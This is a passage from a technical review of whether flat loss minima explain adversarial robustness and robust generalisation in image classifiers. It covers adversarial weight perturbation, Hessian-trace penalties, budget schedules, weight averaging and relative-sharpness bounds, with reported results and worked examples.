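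The results also depended heavily on which settings varied. When only early stopping changed, the correlation between average-case flatness and the gap had a mean of −0.30 but a standard deviation of 0.71. Each of these comparisons involved just two networks, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1 unless the two tied. The correlation with robust test accuracy was more consistent, with a mean of −0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so the flatter network in each pair was usually the more robust one, as Stutz and colleagues found.

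*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) says that a reliable measure of robust generalisation is hard to find, and cites similar problems with margins and smoothness. Kim and colleagues extended their test to more than 100 RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The measures they report as consistent across all three datasets are based on margins and input gradients, not flatness.

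### The same difficulties in ordinary training

Studies that used no adversarial attacks have found similar inconsistencies, so the problem is not peculiar to adversarial training. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%, which largely removes differences in fit. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had clearly higher test error. When the researchers combined the augmentation groups, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the logits. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalisation, so sharper networks tended to have lower test error.

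Results from larger models gave no more support to the idea that sharpness predicts generalisation. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04 on any test set.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger learning rates were flatter, especially among those with the same augmentation. Large learning rates can improve generalisation when a network trains from scratch. In fine-tuning, they can damage useful features it has already learned and make it worse on unfamiliar data. Flatness then appears to help when training from scratch and to harm in fine-tuning, although the learning rate may be responsible for both effects.

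Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a simple linear model in which they knew what determined generalisation. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The sum predicts generalisation well if only a few inputs matter, but the largest coefficient is a better predictor if many matter about equally, so no single measure works for all data even in this model.

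Averages over many experiments can hide such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) also studied ordinary training, evaluating 24 measures in about 1.6 million ranking tests. Each measure failed under at least one set of training conditions, even those that had looked good on average. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile and recommends testing whether they remain stable under modest changes in training that barely affect generalisation. Stutz and colleagues' measures remain stable under weight rescaling, but retraining the same baseline changed worst-case flatness considerably.

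### Why a correlation across budgets is hard to interpret

Stutz and colleagues and Kim and colleagues mostly compared networks at a budget of 8/255. Testing whether larger budgets hurt generalisation by making solutions sharper requires comparing networks across budgets. In Yamada and colleagues' networks, both the sharpness of the robust loss and the generalisation gap increased with the budget. One would see this pattern whether sharpness caused the gap or had no effect on it.

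A larger perturbation budget can widen the robust generalisation gap even if sharpness has no effect on the gap. The network has to classify a larger region around every image correctly, and it may learn to do so around the training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. The larger budget can separately sharpen the loss by leaving more training images poorly fitted. Sharpness and the gap would then rise together because the larger budget increases both.

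An invented example shows how misleading the combined data can be. Suppose that researchers train two networks at each of three budgets:

| Budget | Network | Sharpness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | A | 100 | 8 |
| 4/255 | B | 120 | 7 |
| 8/255 | C | 200 | 13 |
| 8/255 | D | 220 | 12 |
| 16/255 | E | 400 | 22 |
| 16/255 | F | 420 | 21 |

At every budget, the sharper network has the smaller gap. Across all six networks, however, Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and the gap is 0.6, because 12 of the 15 pairs compare networks with different budgets. Someone who saw only the combined result might try to reduce the gap by flattening the solutions, and slightly widen it instead.

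At a fixed budget, Kim and colleagues found wider gaps in networks that fitted their attacked training images more closely, but when Yamada and colleagues compared networks across budgets, the gaps were wider in those that fitted these images less closely. These results suggest that the relationship between sharpness and the gap could also change direction, so a relationship found at one budget need not hold across budgets.

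The gap between robust training and test accuracy can also shrink as the perturbation budget grows. If the budget is so large that training collapses to a constant classifier, robust accuracy is at chance on both training and test images, so the gap is close to zero. A study that included such networks could find a strong correlation between sharpness and the gap, none, or a negative one, depending on the number and size of the budgets it covered.

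Gaps at 4/255 and 16/255 refer to different tasks, so testing all the networks at the same budget would make their gaps easier to compare. The comparison would still be confounded because the networks trained at different budgets. Adjusting for the budget statistically is also difficult with one network per budget, because sharpness doesn't vary within a budget. Researchers would need several networks at each budget that differ in sharpness but fit their attacked training images equally well. Kim and colleagues' comparison within narrow bands of robust training loss comes closest to this, but it covers only 8/255, where flatness had no clear link with the gap.

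## Does flattening the solution improve robustness?

Deliberately flattening a solution is a better test of whether flatness causes robustness than comparing networks that happen to differ in sharpness, but only if the method changes nothing else that affects robustness. Several methods designed to flatten adversarially trained networks make them more robust. However, these methods also tend to keep the networks from closely fitting their adversarial training images, and in some experiments a flatter solution was no more robust.

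### Attacking the weights as well as the inputs

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, train networks to withstand small harmful changes to their weights as well as their inputs. Their method, AWP, minimises

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ L_\varepsilon(w+v),\qquad \|v^{(l)}\|\le\gamma\,\|w^{(l)}\|\ \text{for every layer } l.$$

Each training step on a batch of images has four parts:

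1. PGD attacks the images at the current weights *w*.
2. With the attacked images held fixed, the algorithm computes the gradient *g* of the batch loss with respect to the weights. It shifts each layer in the direction that raises the loss, by *v*⁽ˡ⁾ = γ‖*w*⁽ˡ⁾‖ *g*⁽ˡ⁾/‖*g*⁽ˡ⁾‖.
3. It computes the gradient again at the shifted weights *w* + *v*, on the same attacked images.
4. It removes the shift and applies the new gradient to the original weights, so that *w* becomes *w* − η∇*L*(*w* + *v*).

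With γ = 0.01, a layer whose weights have length 20 moves by 0.2. The procedure adds about 8% to training time. Wu and colleagues found that five or ten steps of weight attack worked about as well as one, and that alternating between the image and weight attacks more than once helped little. By default, the algorithm does not attack the images again after shifting the weights, so it can miss the worst combination of image and weight changes.

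The method does not penalise only curvature. For a small shift, the loss at the shifted weights is approximately

$$L_\varepsilon(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w^{(l)}\|\,\|g^{(l)}\|+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv.$$

The sum measures how steeply the loss slopes, and only the last term measures how much it curves. Adversarial training often stops where the loss still slopes, so the slope can account for much of the penalty.

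AWP also does not necessarily lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In the two-weight model with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², suppose each weight is its own layer and training starts near *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1, where the sharpness is about 100. The weight attack changes both weights by the same percentage, so the gradient at the shifted point has the same direction as at the original point. With small training steps, AWP therefore ends at nearly the same solution as ordinary gradient descent. An attack that moved the weights by a fixed total length would instead mostly change *b*, and training would drift towards *a* = *b* = 1, where the sharpness is 2. The relative limit makes AWP insensitive to how the layers are scaled, but the flatness it promotes is therefore relative to the size of the weights.

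### How much robustness does the weight attack add?

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on three datasets. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, first without AWP and then with it. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on test images under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Dataset and norm | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint | Clean, best checkpoint |
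|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.8 → 55.4 | 44.4 → 54.7 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.2 → 72.7 | 65.9 → 72.1 | 89.6 → 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.2 → 30.7 | 20.8 → 30.3 | 56.3 → 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.3 → 45.6 | 35.3 → 44.7 | 62.7 → 65.1 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.4 → 59.1 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 92.2 → 93.9 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.9 → 72.6 | 65.0 → 67.7 | 93.7 → 96.0 |

Robust accuracy rose in every case. The gains persisted under AutoAttack, though they were sometimes smaller. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% with plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. The gain was smaller with a method that uses extra unlabelled images, from 59.5% to 60.1%. Most of the baseline figures in this comparison seem to come from a public leaderboard, so differences between training set-ups could account for part of the gains.

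To check whether AWP flattened the loss, Wu and colleagues moved the trained weights along random, filter-normalised directions and attacked the images again at each point. The loss curves became flatter as γ increased, and the robust generalisation gap shrank. Random directions can miss sharp ones, but Stutz and colleagues' AWP network was much flatter than their baseline on both average-case and worst-case measures.

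However, most of the reduction in the gap came from a poorer fit to the training images. In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, AWP cut the gap by 40.9 points, of which 32.4 came from higher robust training error and 8.5 from lower robust test error. The smaller gap by itself is therefore weak evidence that flatness helped the network generalise.

Early stopping accounts for much of the gain in test accuracy as well. At the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, AWP was 10.3 points ahead of plain adversarial training. Stopping the plain run at its best checkpoint would have recovered 8.4 of those points. Comparing the two methods at their best checkpoints gives a better measure of the remaining benefit, and there AWP was 2.6 points ahead.

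Wu and colleagues also tried other forms of regularisation, including penalties on the size of the weights and two kinds of data augmentation, mixup (which blends pairs of images) and cutout (which masks part of each image). None beat early stopping. This suggests that the weight attack does more than ordinary regularisation, though flatness is not necessarily the reason.

Alternatively, the weight attack may work like a stronger attack on the inputs. For a linear classifier with a single training example and an ℓ2 budget, the input attack lowers the margin by ε‖*w*‖. The weight attack then lowers it by a further γ‖*w*‖‖*x*′‖, where *x*′ is the attacked input. An input attack alone, with a budget of ε + γ‖*x*′‖, would raise the loss by as much as the two attacks together. If ε and ‖*x*′‖ are both 0.5 and γ is 0.01, this budget is 0.505.

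When a batch has many examples, the same weight shift applies to all of them, so it cannot be the worst one for every image. In a deep network, the shifts in different layers can also compound, which makes it hard to calculate an equivalent input budget. One could test this explanation by training without the weight attack at several slightly larger input budgets and choosing the network whose robust training loss matches AWP's. If that network were as robust as AWP's at the original budget but less flat, flatness would be unlikely to explain AWP's gain.

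### Flatter solutions that were no more robust

In several cases in the same experiments, more flatness did not bring more robustness. Wu and colleagues' flattest AWP network, trained with γ = 0.02, had the smallest generalisation gap, but it was less robust on both training and test data than with a smaller γ. In this comparison, which covered plain adversarial training and TRADES, the best results came with γ between 0.001 and 0.005.

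Random weight shifts show more clearly that a flatter loss does not guarantee better robustness. A random direction raises the loss much less than one chosen by an attack, so the shifts had to be very large to have a noticeable effect. Random shifts of up to γ = 0.3 barely changed flatness or test robustness. At γ = 1, where the shift is as long as the layer's own weights, training with random shifts made the loss about as flat as AWP did at γ = 0.005, but test robustness fell because the network could no longer fit its training images well.

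Compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and training with extra unlabelled images, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness. The network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images when training stopped. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness narrows the gap but improves test robustness only if the network also fits its attacked training images well.

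These cases show that flatter is not always better. However, the flatter networks also fitted their training images less well, so flatness may still help when networks fit equally well. Testing this requires comparing flat and sharp networks with the same average robust training loss. Their distributions of losses across images must also be compared, because the same average can come from many moderately fitted images or from a mixture of very easy and very hard ones.

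### Which examples should influence the weight attack?

That distribution matters for AWP. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight shifts ranging from one eighth of a reference size to eight times that size. Small shifts improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it significantly. They argue that a network uses some of its capacity to withstand weight changes, which leaves less for withstanding attacks on its inputs. They think AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

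They then computed the weight shift from only some of the attacked images in each batch, chosen by their loss. Using only low-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images did not prevent it and made the network less robust. They argue that avoiding robust overfitting requires keeping the network from memorising images it already classifies easily under attack.

Ordinary AWP does the opposite and emphasizes hard images. In the two-class case, the gradient of an example's cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. If two images are otherwise equally sensitive to the weights, a hard one with *p* = 0.1 contributes 90 times as much to the weight shift as an easy one with *p* = 0.99. Hard images can therefore dominate the attack, even though the easy images were the ones that mattered in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

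The modified method computes the weight shift only from images whose loss is below a chosen threshold. It therefore does not shift the weights early in training, when nearly every attacked image has a high loss. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this raised the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD to 58.6%, compared with 55.5% for AWP and 52.3% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 58.0%, 54.6% and 45.1%.

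The gain over AWP depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. In a further CIFAR-10 comparison, probably with a wide ResNet, the modified method reached 62.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 58.6% for AWP. Under an attack that directly compares the scores of the correct and incorrect classes, the accuracies were 56.6% and 55.8%, which reduced the advantage from 4.3 points to 0.8. Much of the improvement under PGD may therefore come from making the cross-entropy loss harder to attack.

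Even so, these experiments make it harder to attribute AWP's gain to flatness of the average loss. If that were the cause, protecting the network against the worst weight shift for the whole batch should help more than protecting it against a shift chosen from easy images alone, but it helped less. A direct test would measure both networks with the same attack on the weights and check whether the more robust one is less flat.

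### Penalising the trace of the Hessian

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, add a curvature term to the training objective itself. They start from a linear version of the PAC-Bayes bound, which has no square root and is therefore easier to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_\varepsilon^{\text{test}}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L_\varepsilon^{\text{train}}]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+C.$$

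*P* is Gaussian noise around zero with variance σ₀², *Q* is Gaussian noise around the trained weights, β sets the balance between the terms, and *C* does not depend on *Q*. The derivation lets each weight have its own noise variance. It replaces the noisy training loss with a second-order approximation and then finds the variance that minimises the right-hand side. A weight whose own second derivative is *h* should get noise of variance

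$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+\beta\sigma_0^2h}.$$

The noise should therefore be smaller in directions where the loss curves more. Substituting this variance back into the bound gives a cost of ln(1 + βσ₀²*h*)/(2β) for each weight. For small values, ln(1 + *z*) is close to *z*, and the costs add up to a multiple of the Hessian trace. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$L_\varepsilon^{\text{train}}(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

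Replacing the logarithm can only increase the bound, so the bound remains valid after this step, but it can greatly overstate the contribution of sharp directions. At *z* = 1 the overstatement is 44%. The derivation also drops higher-order terms, and the size of the trace penalty is tuned for accuracy in the experiments. The final objective is therefore based on a bound but does not guarantee a particular test loss.

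Computing the trace of the whole Hessian at every training step would be too slow, and random estimates were too noisy for training. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise only the top layer, where the trace has an exact formula. If *z*′ is the vector of features that this layer receives for an attacked image, and *p*_c are the predicted class probabilities, the trace for that image is

$$\|z'\|^2\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big).$$

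This formula holds the attacked image fixed, so it gives part of the fixed-example trace. The network can reduce this part by producing shorter feature vectors or by becoming more confident. The penalty does not depend on whether the confident prediction is correct. With two classes, the factor in brackets is twice the confidence factor *p*(1 − *p*).

The rescaling objection applies here too. Halving the features and doubling the top-layer weights divides the top-layer trace by four without changing any output. The penalty on weight size discourages such rescaling, but the measure still depends on scale.

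Although the formula covers only one layer, its gradient reaches the earlier layers through the features. In a small test on 500 points from a synthetic two-class dataset, penalising only the top layer of a three-layer network reduced the trace of the whole network. After about 60 epochs, the reduction was nearly as large as from penalising all layers. Wang and colleagues also prove, for feed-forward ReLU networks, that quantities in the top layer, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights, bound the corresponding quantities in the layer below. The bound can become very loose over many layers, and the theorem does not cover the vision transformers used in their main experiments.

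These transformers started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and their CIFAR training data included a million added synthetic images. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack's two main gradient-based attacks, for networks trained with plain adversarial training and with three additions to it. All perturbation budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm. Hybrid-L16 combines a convolutional network with a transformer.

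| Dataset, budget and network | No addition | Weight averaging | AWP | Trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ViT-L16 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, Hybrid-L16 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, ViT-L16 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, Hybrid-L16 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ViT-B16 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 42.2 |
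| ImageNet, 4/255, ViT-L16 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 |

On the CIFAR datasets, most differences between training with the trace penalty and training with nothing added are too small to be reliable. The researchers say a difference there should be at least one percentage point to count, a threshold that accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. The clearest exception was with TRADES, where the penalty raised the Hybrid-L16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 30.6% to 34.1%.

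The ImageNet gains are much larger. For the ViT-L16 at 4/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 4.7 points and clean accuracy from 75.4% to 75.8%. With TRADES, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 40.9% to 48.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 70.1%. When the researchers reduced the weight TRADES puts on robustness, the penalised network beat the unpenalised one on both measures, with 78.7% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy.

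This is good evidence that the penalty can improve robustness, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. The accuracy results come from large transformers, while the evidence that the penalty lowers the whole-network trace comes from a tiny network. AWP, which also aims at flatness, gave almost no improvement on ImageNet. AWP may have failed to flatten these transformers, or the trace penalty may help in another way, such as by limiting the size of the features.

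A control experiment could penalise only the squared length of the features, with the penalty strength set so that the average feature length is the same as under the trace penalty. If robustness improved equally, the curvature part of the formula would probably be unnecessary. Recording the feature length and the confidence factor separately would show how much each contributes to lowering the trace penalty.

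### Raising the budget gradually

Liu and colleagues do not penalise sharpness. Because they found that large budgets make the robust loss harder to optimise, they start training with a small budget and increase it. In their linear schedule, the budget at epoch *d* of a warm-up period of *D* epochs is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac dD,$$

limited to the range from zero to the target budget. If ε_min is zero and ε_max is twice the target, for example, the budget reaches the target halfway through the period and then stays there. A cosine schedule does the same with a smoother start.

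They combined these schedules with periodic restarts. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate and the budget restart after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. The method saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. The table gives robust test error in per cent for ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack is AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, run for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

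| Budget during training | One network, no restarts | Three networks, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.26 | 50.29 |
| Cosine increase | 56.16 | 49.71 |
| Linear increase | 55.69 | 49.73 |

Raising the budget linearly lowered the error by about 1.6 points without restarts and 0.6 points with them. Restarts and ensembling lowered it by 7.0 points even with a constant budget, which is more than 90% of the total improvement from 57.26% to 49.73%.

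Sharpness cannot straightforwardly explain the gain from ensembling, because three combined networks are not a single solution with one Hessian. Combining predictions can reduce errors even if each network is as sharp as before. The restarts could also help by limiting robust overfitting. The figures without restarts come from the final network after 200 epochs, which may have overfitted, whereas the ensemble includes a network saved at epoch 100. Clean error rose from 18.62% to 21.00% when restarts and ensembling were added at a constant budget, which would fit this explanation.

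Testing each of the three saved networks alone and comparing them with the best checkpoint from a run without restarts would help separate these effects. Measuring their sharpness on the same robust loss would then show whether the budget schedule selects flatter weights or only makes them easier to reach.

Some evidence suggests that the schedule itself helps optimisation. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, gradually increasing the budget made training work over a wider range of learning rates, speeding it up at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead did not help similarly, so the improvement does not seem to come simply from taking smaller steps at first. But the final loss function is the same under every schedule, and training can reach a good solution more reliably without that solution being flat.

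### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it for predictions. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, each update takes 99.5% of the previous average and 0.5% of the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method for ordinary training, arguing that it leads to wider minima.

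In the comparison of transformers, the flattening method's effect on robustness was inconsistent. With plain adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points for the ViT-L16 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point for the ViT-B16 on ImageNet, but lowered it by 4.5 points for the Hybrid-L16 on CIFAR-10. With TRADES on ImageNet, it raised the ViT-L16's robust accuracy from 40.9% to 44.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 77.8% to 72.7%.

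Averaging can help for reasons other than flatness. Suppose a weight bounces between −0.1 and 0.1 in a valley with loss 5*w*². The loss is 0.05 at both ends and zero at their average, but the curvature is 10 everywhere, so averaging lowers the loss without making the solution flatter. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training could have much the same effect. A suitable control would therefore be a run whose learning rate is lowered until it reaches the averaged network's robust training loss. If the averaged network were still more robust than the control, and also flatter, the case for flatness would be stronger.

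### Making the loss linear in the inputs

Some methods that smooth the loss act on the inputs instead of the weights. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses such a method to repair single-step adversarial training, which computes each attack with one gradient step. This training takes little compute but can suddenly fail, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network keeps getting better at resisting the single-step attack, but its accuracy under the multi-step PGD attack drops to zero.

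A single step finds the worst input only if the loss changes almost linearly within the budget. Li and Yu observed that the failure coincided with a sudden loss of this linearity. They therefore penalise the difference between the actual loss and its linear approximation:

$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|.$$

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with this penalty reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain single-step training scored 0%, an improved version with a random starting point scored 41.5%, and seven-step PGD training scored 43.4%.

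The natural explanation is that the penalty keeps the training attack effective. The penalty flattens the loss in input space, not weight space. A second version of the method adds flooding, which reverses the direction of training when the loss falls below a set level. For example, with a level of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts as 0.6. Flooding raised AutoAttack accuracy to 45.8%.

Li and Yu chose flooding because they expected it to find flatter minima, but it also directly prevents the network from fitting its training images too closely. Stopping the unflooded run when it first reaches the same loss level would help separate these explanations. If that run matched the flooded one, flatness would not be needed to explain the extra 1.5 points.

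### Changing the optimiser

The choice of optimiser can change robustness without any explicit search for flatness. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, which rescales each matrix of weight updates so that it stretches its inputs about equally in all directions and no one direction dominates the update.

Their theory limits each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can amplify its input. This limit relates more directly to the network's sensitivity to its inputs than to sharpness. After enough training, the limit is roughly the larger of the layer's initial spectral norm and one divided by the weight decay. With the weight decay of 0.0005 used on CIFAR-10, it is loose enough to let a single layer amplify its input about 2,000 times.

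For a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 45.8% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW. By the end of training, SGD had dropped to 41.7%, while Muon, despite its lower peak, was almost unchanged at 43.7%.

If Muon's final network were flatter, the comparison would again not separate the effect of flatness from that of robust overfitting, because Muon may fit the attacked training images faster or slower than the other optimiser. Its spectral limit may also affect input sensitivity directly. Comparing the sharpness of the two optimisers' networks at equal robust training loss, with a measure that accounts for weight size, would help separate these effects.

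## Does flatness under ordinary training make a network robust?

The flattening methods described so far were all applied to networks trained on attacked images. Flatness of the clean loss can also protect a network trained without them, because changing the input to a layer has the same effect as changing the layer's weights. But this protection is weak at the usual attack budgets, and a network can be extremely flat and still fail on every attacked image. If the protection were stronger, ordinary training with a suitable optimiser could replace some adversarial training, which takes several times as much computation.

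Earlier results do not settle this. Yao and colleagues found flatter solutions after adversarial training, but this does not show that flatter solutions are more robust. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness was best predicted by the flatness of the robust loss, which ordinary training does not minimize.

### An input change as a weight change

Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W*, and an attacker adds δ to the input. Leaving *x* alone and changing the weights can produce the same output:

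$$\Big(W+\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x=Wx+W\delta=W(x+\delta).$$

The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the loss is the same. The weight change has length ‖*W*δ‖/‖*x*‖, which is at most a fraction ‖δ‖/‖*x*‖ of the length of *W*. A CIFAR-10 image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7. For such an image, an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 corresponds to a weight change of at most 1.8%, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to at most 6.3%. If no first-layer change up to that size raises the loss on the image much, no attack within the budget does either.

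Curvature obeys a similar rule. For the loss on one example, let λ_w be the largest Hessian eigenvalue in the first-layer weights and λ_x the largest in the input. Then

$$\lambda_x\ \le\ \frac{\|W\|_2^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\lambda_w,$$

where ‖*W*‖₂ is the spectral norm. Flatness in the weights therefore limits curvature in the input, but the limit is loose if the weights are large. The one-weight model with loss ½(*wx* − *y*)² is such a case, and Yao and colleagues used a similar least-squares example to warn that the Hessian in the weights does not determine robustness in general.

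The link is weaker still for a whole dataset, because each image needs its own weight change. If *W* = (1, 2) and the attack is δ = (0, 0.5), the matching weight change for the input (3, 4) is (0.12, 0.16), which raises the output from 11 to 12. The same weight change leaves the output for (4, −3) at −2, and matching the attack on that input requires a different change, (0.16, −0.12). Sharpness describes the average loss when all images share one weight change, but an attacker can alter each image separately. If a weight change raised the loss on one of 50,000 images by 5 and left the others alone, the average would rise by only 0.0001.

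Another difficulty is that convolutional layers apply the same few weights at every position in the image, so usually no change to those weights can reproduce an arbitrary attack.

### What a flat final layer guarantees

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, apply the same idea to a network's final layer. They write the network as a feature extractor φ, followed by a weight matrix *w* and the softmax. For one example, their measure is the Hessian trace in *w* times the squared length of *w*:

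$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

They call it relative sharpness because higher values mean a sharper loss. Wang and colleagues penalised the same trace. Multiplying it by ‖*w*‖² removes the rescaling problem that affects their penalty.

Their theorem assumes that every input has length at most 1, that the feature vector has length at least *r*, and that the features change by at most *L* times the change in the input. An ℓ2 attack of length ε can then move the features by at most *L*ε. This has the same effect on the logits as changing *w* by a fraction of at most *L*ε/*r* of its length. A Taylor expansion in the weights then limits the rise in loss. For *k* classes and *m* features, at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the bound is

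$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\varepsilon^3}{24r^3}\,km\,L^6.$$

As in Yamada and colleagues' theorem, the proof treats the slope of the loss as zero on each example, not just on average. For cross-entropy, the slope on an example is zero only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, in which case κ is also zero. With two classes and a probability close to 1, the slope term the proof omits is larger than the curvature term until the attack can move the logits by about 1.4. Both terms shrink as the network grows more confident, so the qualitative conclusion that the loss changes little near a confidently classified image still holds.

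The second term of the bound does not depend on κ, so making the final layer flatter helps only up to a point. Suppose the loss may rise by at most 0.69, which keeps the prediction correct if the clean loss is close to zero. With ten classes, 512 features and *r* = 1, the guaranteed radius cannot exceed 0.15 if *L* is 1, or 0.0015 if *L* is 10. For images scaled to length 1, the usual ℓ2 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is about 0.018. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

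They also state that the radius grows as κ^(−1/3) when sharpness falls. That rate does not follow from their bound. If the allowed rise in loss is τ and the curvature term dominates, solving the bound gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac rL\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\kappa}},$$

so the radius grows as κ^(−1/2). The derivation in the 2025 preprint makes an algebraic slip when it divides the cubic equation by one of its coefficients.

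### Flat regions that contain adversarial examples

To vary sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final-layer weights of a normally trained ResNet-18 by a factor that ranged from 0.25 to 50 on CIFAR-10. Larger factors make the network more confident and the clean loss flatter without changing the predicted classes.

They attacked the original network with 25 PGD steps at a tiny ℓ2 budget of 0.025, which left its accuracy at 90.3%. They then measured the loss of each scaled network along the attack's path. At large scaling factors, the loss usually barely rose. For one image at *s* = 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply. The flat region was wider around images with lower sharpness, though this relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

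The two-class loss log(1 + e^(−*sm*)) shows the same behaviour, where *m* is the margin before scaling and *s* is the scaling factor. At margins of 1, 0 and −1, the loss is 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31 when *s* is 1, and practically 0, 0.69 and 50 when *s* is 50. Increasing *s* flattens the loss on the correct side of the decision boundary without moving the boundary further from the image.

Scaling can make a network appear robust to an attack. Under ten PGD steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the unscaled ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy, while the same network with *s* = 100 had 93%, equal to its clean accuracy. But the scaled networks misclassified every adversarial image computed against the unscaled network. PGD probably failed because the gradients became too small for the computer to represent, a form of gradient masking. The true robust accuracy had not changed, so even extreme flatness of the clean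 loss cannot guarantee robustness.

Networks with similar flatness can also differ greatly in robustness. Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 they had adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They found flat regions about 20 times as wide around its images, but describe the trace as similar, apparently 1.0 compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. They attribute the difference to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

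Adversarial images can lie in flat regions. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had already studied adversarial examples using relative flatness. The later paper tracks sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. Sharpness rose quickly, peaked near the decision boundary and fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. The confidence factor *p*(1 − *p*) explains the fall, because it is as small when the network is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. Estimates for four earlier layers of a wide ResNet showed the same pattern.

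In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished clean images from adversarial ones with about 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could probably stop the attack before the image reached the flat region, so the result is weak evidence for a practical defence.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) resembles adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) but trains on clean images. At each training step, SAM shifts the weights by a distance ρ in the direction that raises the clean loss fastest, then updates the original weights with the gradient from the shifted point.

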